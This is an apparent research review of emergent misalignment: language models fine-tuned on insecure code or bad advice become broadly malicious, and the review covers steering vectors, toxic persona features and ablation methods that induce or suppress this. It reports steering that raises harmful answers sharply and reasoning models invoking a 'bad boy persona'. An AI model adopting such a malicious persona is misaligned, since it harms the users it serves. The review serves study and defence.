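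The most effective feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and it answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, adds that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. It also calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" because, at the steering strength needed, answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

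The other nine features also work in both directions, and several concern sarcasm. The toxic persona feature makes the model recommend illegal acts more often but doesn't cause factual errors, while a satire feature does. Compared with models trained on subtly bad advice, models trained on obviously bad advice give more satirical answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction is more active in them. The toxic persona is the strongest single control, but fine-tuning seems to change a mixture of features, since none of the fine-tuned models behaved just like the original model steered with any one feature.

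In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features that became less active after the same fine-tuning. Many of them concern explanations, advice and answers to questions. The feature that weakened most is especially active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding it back restored the fine-tuned models more cleanly than any other feature did, lowering misalignment to below 1% in every model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

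Many of the features that restored alignment best could barely cause misalignment when OpenAI reversed them. For example, subtracting this assistant feature from the original model made its answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical" rather than malicious. Misaligned behaviour apparently has separate directions of its own. This is probably the most direct evidence against the idea that reversing the features behind a model's good behaviour would invert its character.

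### A villain learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give them. They also found that training can cause emergent misalignment when it only rewards bad answers, without giving the model examples to copy. They take this as a sign that the training draws on something the model already represents.

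There is good evidence that a suitable representation exists early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had partly trained versions of OLMo-3-7B continue stories about a harmful character and a harmless one, then took the difference between the mean activations for each. They found an "evil" direction within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It may exist even earlier, since the method only works once a model writes coherent text. They found a similar result in Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data.

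These early directions still made the finished chat model's answers more evil, although later directions had stronger effects. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. Many different directions can therefore bring out the same trait, and an effective direction isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

Training the model as an assistant didn't erase the evil direction. Steering with it still worked after DPO, the stage in which Berg and Kaiser found that valence begins to guide choices, though the effect was weaker. Adding the direction can therefore make the model act as a character it learned long before it learned to be an assistant, without having to invert the assistant's values.

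### Misalignment from steering alone

The experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o showed that steering can misalign a model without changing its weights. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, studied how the effect depends on steering strength. They took steering vectors from models fine-tuned on insecure code, added them to the original models, and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent.

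In Qwen3.5-27B, the share of such answers rose from 0.32% at a steering strength of 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 12.78% at 3 and to zero at 5. At 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count. The zero therefore reflects incoherence rather than recovered good behaviour, and it doesn't show that very strong steering is safe.

Steering made all six models that Cao and colleagues tested more harmful. On one set of harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers at most 2.88% of the time. With steering, the rate ranged from 11.18% in Gemma3-12B to 57.51% in Qwen2.5-32B, and in every model it was higher than after fine-tuning on the insecure code itself. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the effect doesn't come from just any fine-tuning vector. But the full effect requires more than one dimension. When they restricted the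 steering to a smaller subspace, the effect grew quickly over the first few dimensions and levelled off only at ten.

Cao and colleagues regard steering as more dangerous than fine-tuning, partly because the harmful answers were clearer and contained less stray code. But both of their tests consist of harmful requests, which a model can fail just by complying, so the results may reflect refusal more than the model's character. The 50% rate in Qwen2.5-14B is better evidence of broad misalignment because the questions in that test were harmless, so any harmful content had to come from the model.

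### How easily does the model come back?

Wang and colleagues largely reversed misalignment in GPT-4o with little further training. The model had been fine-tuned on insecure code, and after 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 examples of good health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The two repairs weren't equivalent, because by the end of longer training the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Some broader kinds of misbehaviour also remained above their original level in both models.

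Rao and colleagues urge caution about such quick recoveries. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. At first, just 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

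This shows that a change in style can look like a lasting change in values, but it doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which used a different model and different data. Rao and colleagues also failed to find a stable internal sign of the transition. Earlier work had reported that the adapter's vectors rotate sharply when misalignment appears, but in Rao and colleagues' runs the two did not coincide. They tracked changes in the adapter's weights, not the activation directions that other researchers used for steering, so their finding doesn't contradict the steering results.

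Steering towards a single good trait can partly restore a model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests this on Llama-3.3-70B, after training on risky financial advice had raised its misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% with one version of the method and 74.6% with another, compared with 56.3% before fine-tuning. But 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers, respectively, were still misaligned, so making the model more honest than it originally was did not fully undo the rest of the damage. The original honesty direction still works in the misaligned model, which shows that fine-tuning hasn't reversed it.

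### How much of the behaviour turns bad?

Most of the misaligned models here give bad answers 10% to 50% of the time, whereas a model with inverted values should give them to nearly every question that allows one. The Qwen2.5-14B chat model reached 50% at its best steering setting, and Qwen2.5-3B reached 50.7% after training on risky financial advice, though on only nine prompts.

These percentages understate the damage. In the Llama model with 40.7% misaligned answers, the mean alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. If every misaligned answer had scored zero and the others had stayed as good as before, the mean would have been about 58.5, so many of the answers that didn't count as misaligned must also have been worse. Still, a mean near the middle of the scale is far from a reversal. A model that sometimes adopts another character would produce this kind of mixture, and the written reasoning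 of some OpenAI reasoning models mentioned such a character, for example a "bad boy persona".

The misbehaviour is also uneven across topics, which matters because a true inversion should extend to all of them. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, they report the change as

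Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is 0 for no change and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. For example, a rise in deception from 60% to 80% gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. They excluded questions from the same field as the training data and ran controls with good answers, which produced changes near zero.

The average change ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons changed least, by at most 0.176 in any model. The effect can be narrow. In Gemma-4-31B, deception changed by 0.425, but none of the other seven behaviours changed by more than 0.066. The usual single score doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

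Some of the damage is a general decline in answer quality. All eight models became less coherent on average, and Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points. Ministral, the most susceptible model, also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its high score may reflect reduced ability rather than a change in values.

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the most resistant, possibly because newer training makes a model's character harder to change. But Qwen3.8's near-perfect result may instead reflect a limitation of the LoRA adapters, which couldn't alter the components that move information between tokens in 48 of the model's 64 layers.

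## Why does reversing a direction often break a model instead?

A trained network does not treat a direction r and its reverse −r symmetrically, even though switching between them only requires changing a sign. Training fits each layer to the activations that real text produces, and there may be no text that produces activations far along the reversed direction.

### Joy and anger on the same line

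Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell emotions apart in Reddit comments. They used the probe for joy and anger to steer Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which they had prompted only to write one sentence. At three of the model's 80 layers, they steered towards joy or anger using the same vector at equal strength with opposite signs. In a variant, they steered through neutral, using one vector from the starting emotion to neutral and another from neutral to the target. Three people then rated 20 sentences from each condition on scales from 1 to 10, without knowing which steering had produced them.

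| Steering | Emotional tone (5 is neutral) | Coherence | Recognisable English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% |
| Towards anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% |
| Towards anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% |

Both signs changed the tone as intended, but the model could still write properly under only one of them. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were expletives, while the joyful sentences contained none. Judged only by the tone ratings, this would look like a very successful inversion.

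Choi and Weber suggest that steering pushed the activations off the surface where emotions normally lie. In the models they studied, emotions form a rough V, with neutral at the bottom and positive and negative emotions on the two arms. A straight line from joy to anger crosses the gap between the arms, where activations from real text rarely fall. The detour through neutral was meant to avoid the gap, but it didn't make the angry sentences more coherent. This is a weak test, because adding two vectors at the same layer is the same as adding their sum, so the detour mostly changes where the activation ends up and not how it gets there.

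The curvature is also too slight to be a convincing explanation by itself. In Gemma-2-9B, the path between two emotions along the curved surface was mostly 1.0 to 1.8 times as long as the straight line, and Choi and Weber conclude that linear methods are still a reasonable approximation. They also suggest that safety training may have weakened the model's representation of negative emotions. A simpler explanation is that angry Reddit comments contain a lot of swearing, so the probe may have found swearing as well as anger. The experiment didn't test a random direction for comparison, but the joyful sentences show that a push of this length doesn't break the model in every direction.

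A fixed push is particularly likely to send activations too far, because it is the same wherever they start. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measured how far steered activations were from their target. With a fixed push, this distance grew steadily with the steering strength, to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion, and the text became less coherent. With two methods that adjust the push to each activation, the distance stayed near zero for compassion and rose only to about 15 for honesty.

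### Zero is not neutral

Ablation and reflection both treat a projection of zero as the absence of whatever the direction represents. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that this is often wrong. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant moves the neutral point away from zero.

Suppose harmless requests have an average projection of 8 on the refusal direction and harmful ones 12. The two averages are only 4 apart, but ablation sets both to 0, which moves harmless requests by 8 on average and harmful ones by 12.

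Reflection about zero is worse. Swapping harmful and harmless requests would require reflecting about their midpoint, 10. Reflecting about zero gives the same result as reflecting about a midpoint b and then subtracting 2b, so here it also shifts every activation by 20 in the same direction, five times the gap between the two kinds of request. This unwanted shift can easily outweigh the effect of the reversal.

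The paper's remedy, affine concept editing, replaces an activation's projection with a chosen one:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + (r·μ₀)r + α(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the average activations for harmless and harmful requests. Setting α to 0 gives every request the harmless average (8 in the example), and setting it to 1 gives every request the harmful average (12).

After plain ablation, a recurrent model from the RWKV family answered a harmful request with a jumble of digits and word fragments. With the affine correction and α = 0, it complied in fluent English. Ablation had moved the activations much too far in this model but not in Llama 2, so plain ablation may work well in many transformers because their activations on harmless requests happen to lie close enough to zero. The correction isn't perfect either, since Llama 3 8B was easiest to control at α = −0.5 and 1.5, slightly beyond the two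 averages.

### Several signals for one decision

A model may also have more than one signal for the same decision, which is probably why ablating the preference vector and the moral direction had so little effect. The ablation results don't show whether the remaining signals were already influencing the decision or whether later layers compensated by relying on them more after the removal.

Refusal seems to work differently from preferences, since ablating a single direction from the better cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues was usually enough to stop it. Refusal looks more like a decision that needs several signals together, so removing one prevents it, while preferences look more like decisions for which any one of several signals is enough, so removing one has no effect.

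Reversing a value is difficult because flipping one signal leaves the others unchanged. Later layers then receive a combination that ordinary text may never produce, such as a strong sign that a request is harmful alongside a strong sign that it is fine. The model could become indifferent, answer inconsistently or produce nonsense, and there is no reason to expect it to adopt the opposite value.

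### What else the contrast contains

A direction found by comparing two sets of texts includes everything that differs between them on average. Cao and colleagues took more care than most to avoid this. They ran a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model on identical prompts, then subtracted one's activations from the other's, so differences between prompts cancelled out. Their steering vector still brought programming into unrelated answers. On one test, harmful answers from the steered Qwen3.5-27B averaged 11.4 out of 100 for unrequested code-related content, compared with 40.3 for the fine-tuned model. Subtracting such a vector would push the model away from code as well as from harm.

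The format of the examples also matters. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average, and none was clearly the best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. The effect also varied widely from one example to the next, and steering with +r often had the opposite of its intended effect, which is the effect expected from −r.

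Averaging helps to explain this. If one pair of texts differs by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3), the mean difference is (1, 0), which describes neither pair well. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions and when the two sets of activations are well separated. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes unreliable steering mainly to variation in the direction of the differences, not their size. A researcher can therefore check in advance whether a vector is likely to work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes several measures for doing so, and cites earlier evidence that success often depends more on the dataset than on the model.

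### Steering compared with prompting

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), the best-known comparison of steering methods, had sobering results. It tested steering on two small Gemma models with lists of 500 concepts. A second model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an unreadable answer scored zero even if it was full of the concept.

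Prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. But difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present.

AxBench tested whether steering could add a concept, and many of its concepts have no opposite, so it provides little evidence about inversion. In a later, more relevant test, Clark (2026) tried to make models more honest and less honest, and measured both on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas (*AntiPaSTO*). In Gemma-3-1B, a conventional steering vector changed none of the answers, while telling the model to be honest or dishonest changed 10.0% of the answers that involved honesty. The vector may just have been too weak. The prompts were also much simpler than those in AxBench, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

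### Training one control to work both ways

Clark assumes that a direction which separates two sets of texts won't necessarily control behaviour, so he trains his own method to work with both signs instead of just computing a difference. The training data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest", and stop before the model answers. The method learns small rotations and rescalings of the matrices that write to the residual stream. One coefficient controls all these changes, with +1 for one end of the scale and −1 for the other.

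Let d be the original difference between the honest and dishonest activations, and let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference at +1 and −1. Training rewards a negative value of

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d).

If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.5, their product is −0.4, so the two settings move the model in opposite directions along d. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, the product is +0.4, which training penalises. A second term protects coherence by limiting how much the next-token probabilities can change. A third term requires the model's preference between two answers to fall on opposite sides of its original value at +1 and −1.

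This last requirement is necessary because behaviour does not always change steadily from one end to the other. For example, OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 0.3 for honesty with no instruction, but −0.4 both when prompted to be honest and when prompted to be dishonest. With Clark's method, the score rose steadily from −0.2 at one end to 0.0 without steering and 0.6 at the other.

However, the method changed much more than honesty. In the same OLMo run, the score for correct mathematics went from −0.3 to 0.7, a wider range than for honesty. The results for Gemma-3-1B have the same problem:

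| Method | Honesty answers changed | Changed in the wrong direction | Unrelated answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's method | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompts | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Conventional steering vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The unrelated questions covered topics such as mathematics and favourite colours. A method that changes nearly half of those answers has not isolated honesty, even though it rarely moves honesty in the wrong direction.

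The negative setting often damaged the text sooner than the positive one. Across 500 runs, however, only 8% of questions were consistently harder to steer in the same direction when the random starting point changed. Most of the asymmetry therefore came from the training run and not from a stable ranking of values in the model, so it is not good evidence that the model resists being steered towards dishonesty. The exception was Qwen3 models, which were consistently easier to steer towards dishonesty. Results on larger models depended on a search for good settings, and in Llama-3.1-8B even the best run did worse than prompting.

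### Opposite prompts without opposite effects

Interventions other than vectors can also have asymmetric effects. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five families with pairs of cues that differed only in the option they favoured. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a remark that the user would prefer one of the options.

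On dilemmas from the same collection that Clark used, the cues favouring a value such as courage or loyalty changed 14.3% of individual choices. They changed 24.7% of the choices that had originally gone against the value and 3.8% of those that had originally favoured it. The changes against the cue almost disappeared in the totals, where preferences moved by 12.3 percentage points on average and moved significantly against the cue in only one combination of model, value and cue.

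Cues backfired more often when models had to choose between groups of people. In a task about whom to save from death, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, and in a test of social bias, 10.5% did. In a small pilot on visa applications, GPT-5.2 favoured applicants linked to a Christian parish 89% of the time. This fell to 11% with a sentence saying that the office usually put those applicants first, and rose to 98% with a sentence in favour of the other group, applicants linked to an Islamic centre. The models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination when a cue backfired. Steering has no obvious counterpart to a model recognising and resisting a cue in its prompt, but both kinds of experiment show that you have to test the two directions separately.

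### From no effect to collapse

The effect of steering also depends on its strength, and a simple model explains why. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied a stripped-down network that turns each activation directly into probabilities for the next token. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts that express the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting texts. It follows from their assumptions that steering with strength α changes the token's probability p(z) to

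p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. As α increases, a token becomes more likely while its M is above the current average and less likely afterwards. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then fall. Only those with the highest M keep rising.

For an invented example, suppose a model is about to write an ordinary word (probability 98%, M = 0), a sensible angry word (1.99%, M = 2) or a swear word (0.01%, M = 3):

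| Strength α | Ordinary word | Sensible angry word | Swear word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 81.8% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 57.2% | 42.7% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 93.7% |

At a strength of 1, the model still writes mostly as usual. Around 3, it sounds angry but makes sense, and by 8 it writes little except the swear word. A negative strength shifts probability towards the tokens with the lowest M, which are the most typical of the contrasting texts.

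Real models respond to increasing steering strength in a similar way. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where misalignment peaked at a strength of 2.5 and then declined, Qwen3.5-27B's average coherence fell from 94 out of 100 at a strength of 1 to 4 at a strength of 5. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found a milder version in a small Llama model, whose accuracy on reasoning questions rose with steering strength up to a point and then began to fall.

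The range of strengths that changes a model's values without breaking the model can be narrow, and it varies with the settings and the prompt. When the strength rose from 2.5 to 3, the share of Qwen's answers that were both harmful and coherent fell by about two thirds, yet in Cao and colleagues' main experiment, which used other settings, a strength of 3 produced nearly twice as many such answers. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, the strength at which the effect peaks also differs between prompts, so the same strength can be too weak for one question and break the model's answer to another.

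## Does fine-tuning change values by moving along the same direction?

When researchers steer a model, they choose the direction and how strongly to apply it. In fine-tuning, an optimiser changes the weights to make the training answers more likely, and any broader change in the model's values is a side effect. In some cases, that side effect runs mostly along the misalignment direction, depending on the training data and on how much of the model the training can change. When it does, steering should be a good preview of what fine-tuning can do, and blocking the direction should prevent the damage.

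### Why training arrives at a general solution

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both habits fit the training data, though the narrow one seems more natural to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad one.

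Soligo and colleagues got a model to learn the narrow habit, but only after changing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the training answers. They added a KL divergence term, which grows as the fine-tuned model's predictions move away from the original model's, so training discourages unnecessary changes. The narrow habit then had its own direction, separate from the general misalignment direction that their fine-tunes shared.

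The general solution did better on every reported comparison. It reached a lower loss, and it was more efficient, meaning that it lowered the loss more for a change of the same norm (length). It was also more stable, because disturbing it did less harm. The general direction had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data, so it was probably useful to the model before fine-tuning.

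Efficiency can affect which direction fine-tuning takes. As an invented example, suppose a vector of length 1 in the general direction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, while a vector in the narrow direction must have length 2 to do the same. An optimiser that follows the steepest slope will start off mostly in the general direction and may stay close to it.

Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules. They looked for runs that had both lower training loss and better behaviour than another run, which might indicate a less harmful solution. The gaps they found shrank as they added evaluation questions, as we would expect from noise. In most of their models, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss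 fell.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers written by people. Both the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers caused misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more. Part of the misalignment may therefore come from further training of any kind, and researchers who didn't include a harmless control dataset would attribute all of it to the harmful content.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for a pull towards general misalignment in the first training step on Qwen2.5-14B. The pull is there, but it is a poor sign of harmful intent in the data. The paper compares insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first step on the insecure version did more to make misaligned answers likely on unrelated questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions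 shared, and a first step on ordinary chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on the teaching version gave more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%).

In the same work, the loss around the original model curved about seven times as sharply along the misalignment directions in weight space as along random ones. A flat loss therefore doesn't explain why models drift towards misalignment. The training data must push hard enough to overcome some resistance.

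### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether fine-tuning moves a model along the same direction, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and on bad medical advice, with safe code and good advice as controls. For some models they used LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights, and for others they used full fine-tuning. They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code, 100 times each.

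| Training data (chat model) | Misaligned after LoRA | Misaligned after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code figures combine four runs, and the medical figures come from one. Training on bad medical advice misaligned the model with either method, but training on insecure code did so only with LoRA. The pretrained model, which had no assistant training, showed the same pattern.

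Full fine-tuning produced less misalignment than LoRA, partly because it usually made the model answer in code, even when not asked to, and code rarely counts as misaligned. In one run, only 87 of the model's 800 answers were coherent prose. At a lower learning rate, it gave 429 coherent prose answers, but only 7 of them (1.6%) were misaligned, compared with about 6% for LoRA. The gap also remained when both methods used the same training script. However, one of five LoRA runs showed no misalignment above its control.

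LoRA's rank is the number of dimensions in which the correction can change each weight matrix. When Drake and Eberstadt raised the rank from 1 to 8, 32 and 64, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 7.4%, 5.1% and 1.3%. The learning rate also matters. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 correction learned nothing and the rank-64 correction produced 5.1% misalignment. They therefore treat rank and learning rate together as a measure of how far training has gone. Misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

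They also measured whether each method moved the model's activations along the misalignment direction, which they computed as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine between this direction and the average change in activations is positive when training moved the model towards misalignment. It was +0.11 after LoRA on insecure code and −0.10 after full fine-tuning, so the two methods appeared to move the model in opposite directions.

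That contrast is smaller than it looks, because those activations came from the same answers that defined the direction. On unrelated answers, the cosines were −0.04 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning, so both methods moved the model away, LoRA less so. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved it away about as much as insecure code did (averages of −0.065 and −0.073 over four runs). This seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on code, so it isn't evidence that the model's values improved.

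The weights give clearer evidence that LoRA uses the direction. When LoRA was trained on insecure code, the share of the weight change along the direction was 3.7 times what chance would predict, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. With full fine-tuning, it was about 1.4 times for both datasets.

### Is the direction a cause?

Even if training moves a model along a direction, that direction may not cause the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by taking the direction from a misaligned model and adding it to the activations of a model that shared only its pretraining, for example from a fine-tuned chat model into the raw pretrained one. On average, 2.83% of the resulting answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same length. On 20 new questions, 6.3% of the pretrained model's answers were misaligned with the transplanted direction, compared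 with 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no intervention. The effect is specific to the direction, but it is small.

For the reverse test they needed a model with plenty of misalignment to remove, so they used the one with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Ablating its own direction in the most effective layers cut misaligned answers by about half, from about 21% to 10%. Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%, and ablating the direction from the insecure-code model didn't help either. Ablating the medical direction at every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but also made the answers less coherent.

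The researchers also built a second direction from the original chat model alone, by contrasting its activations under "evil" and "ethical" instructions. Adding this direction to that model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned, while adding the insecure-code direction at the same magnitude produced no misaligned answers in 800. But ablating the instruction-based direction from the medical model didn't reduce misalignment at all. As with the early "evil" directions from pretraining, a direction that makes a model misbehave need not be the one a misaligned model relies on, so successful steering doesn't show how fine-tuning changed the model.

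### How much do the fine-tunes share?

Earlier experiments found a misalignment direction shared by several fine-tuned models, but the similarity may be partly an artifact. Activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, whatever the text is about, so two directions can look alike because both have a large, uninformative component along those dimensions.

The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. If activations normally spread out ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, we can divide the first number by ten to put both axes on the same scale. The directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a similarity of zero. Researchers call this kind of rescaling whitening.

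Drake and Eberstadt found that, after whitening, the directions from insecure code and bad medical advice had a similarity of 0.27. The other five pairs among code, medical, financial and sports data had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Whitening reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Repeated LoRA runs on the same code data gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain such low figures.

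Another result from Li and colleagues, who reported the low similarity between medical advice and insecure code, suggests that the format of the data matters. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The resulting direction had a similarity of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice. When they rewrote the tastes as code, the similarity was −0.12.

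They also tested whether a misalignment direction tracks small changes in behaviour. Adding random tokens to the end of a question can make a fine-tuned model's answers noticeably more or less evil. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, the usual direction had a correlation of −0.06 with these changes, while a direction fitted to that model's responses to other questions had a correlation of 0.55. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5-27B, where the correlation was 0.69 for the usual direction and 0.75 for the fitted one.

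There is also evidence for more overlap, some of it from the weights themselves. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) reports fairly high cosine similarities between the weight changes from different harmful datasets. It also tests mixtures of two fine-tuned models. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are their weight changes and θ₀ the original weights, a mixture has weights

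θ₀ + (1 − t)Δ₁ + tΔ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The mixtures stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. Two unrelated solutions could easily have interfered with each other halfway.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* likewise finds a similarity of 0.90 between directions from separately fine-tuned models, against 0.11 for its comparison directions. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields increased broad misalignment. If each field had its own mechanism, we would expect the effect to weaken, because each field received less data.

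These results are compatible if the fine-tunes share a component that looks larger or smaller depending on how it is measured and how similar the datasets are. The evidence doesn't support the claim that every harmful fine-tune follows the same direction.

### Pushing against the direction during training

If misalignment comes from moving along a direction, pushing the other way during training should reduce it. Drake and Eberstadt tried this with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They subtracted the medical misalignment direction from the activations throughout training and stopped doing so before testing the model.

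| Average over three runs | No steering | Steering away from the direction | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Misalignment rose in every run, probably because the optimiser compensated for the steering. Suppose the training answers require a projection of 5 on the direction, and the model starts at 0. Without steering, the weights have to supply 5. If steering subtracts 4, they have to supply 9, and all 9 remain when the steering stops. Preventative steering does the reverse, adding the direction during training so that the weights have less to supply. Compensation doesn't explain why random steering reduced misalignment. That may have happened because any strong disturbance makes the training answers harder to learn.

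On insecure code, however, ablating the direction throughout LoRA training reduced misalignment. When the model was then tested without the ablation, 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction had been ablated during training instead. The model still wrote insecure code nearly as often.

They explain the difference by how the model learns to fit each dataset. Writing insecure code is far from open malice, and a small LoRA correction has little capacity to learn it as a separate skill, so the model takes a shortcut by moving towards a character who would write such code. If you block the shortcut, the model has to learn the skill itself. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to do that from the start. Bad medical advice is already close to broad misbehaviour, so on their account the model becomes misaligned just by learning the task, through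 many changes at once. If you push against one of these changes, the optimiser counteracts the pressure.

Several measurements fit this account:

- Before fine-tuning, moving the original chat model towards the misalignment direction lowered its loss on insecure code, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on that code, the direction hardly mattered.
- Full fine-tuning on insecure code never produced more than 0.75% misaligned answers at any stage of training, so the model doesn't seem to have taken the shortcut first and dropped it later.
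- When they kept only the largest components of the weight change from bad medical advice, misalignment returned gradually as they kept more components. No small part of the change contained the whole effect.

How openly harmful the data are doesn't explain the results. The sports advice was the most openly harmful of the four datasets but caused 6.4% misalignment under full fine-tuning, while the less openly harmful medical advice caused 21.7%. The direction's effect on the loss after training correctly ranked all four datasets by misalignment, but that is only four data points from single runs, and there was no precise measure of how far each dataset lies from broad misbehaviour.

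In the first of these measurements, moving towards the misalignment direction also lowered the loss on secure code, by about 70% as much as on insecure code (a slope of −0.37 against −0.52). This weakens the shortcut explanation, because most of the apparent shortcut is not specific to writing insecure code.

The difference between the two interventions might matter more than the difference in data. On medical advice, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount, which the weights can cancel by adding it back. On insecure code, they ablated the direction, so anything the weights add along it is removed in the same layers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives some support to this simpler explanation. It ablates a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B, and misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to zero, while ablating random directions changes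 nothing. The 27.7% rate is typical of bad advice and far above what insecure code produced in the same model. However, the ablation also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked much of the training. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient, the signal that tells the optimiser how to change the weights, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

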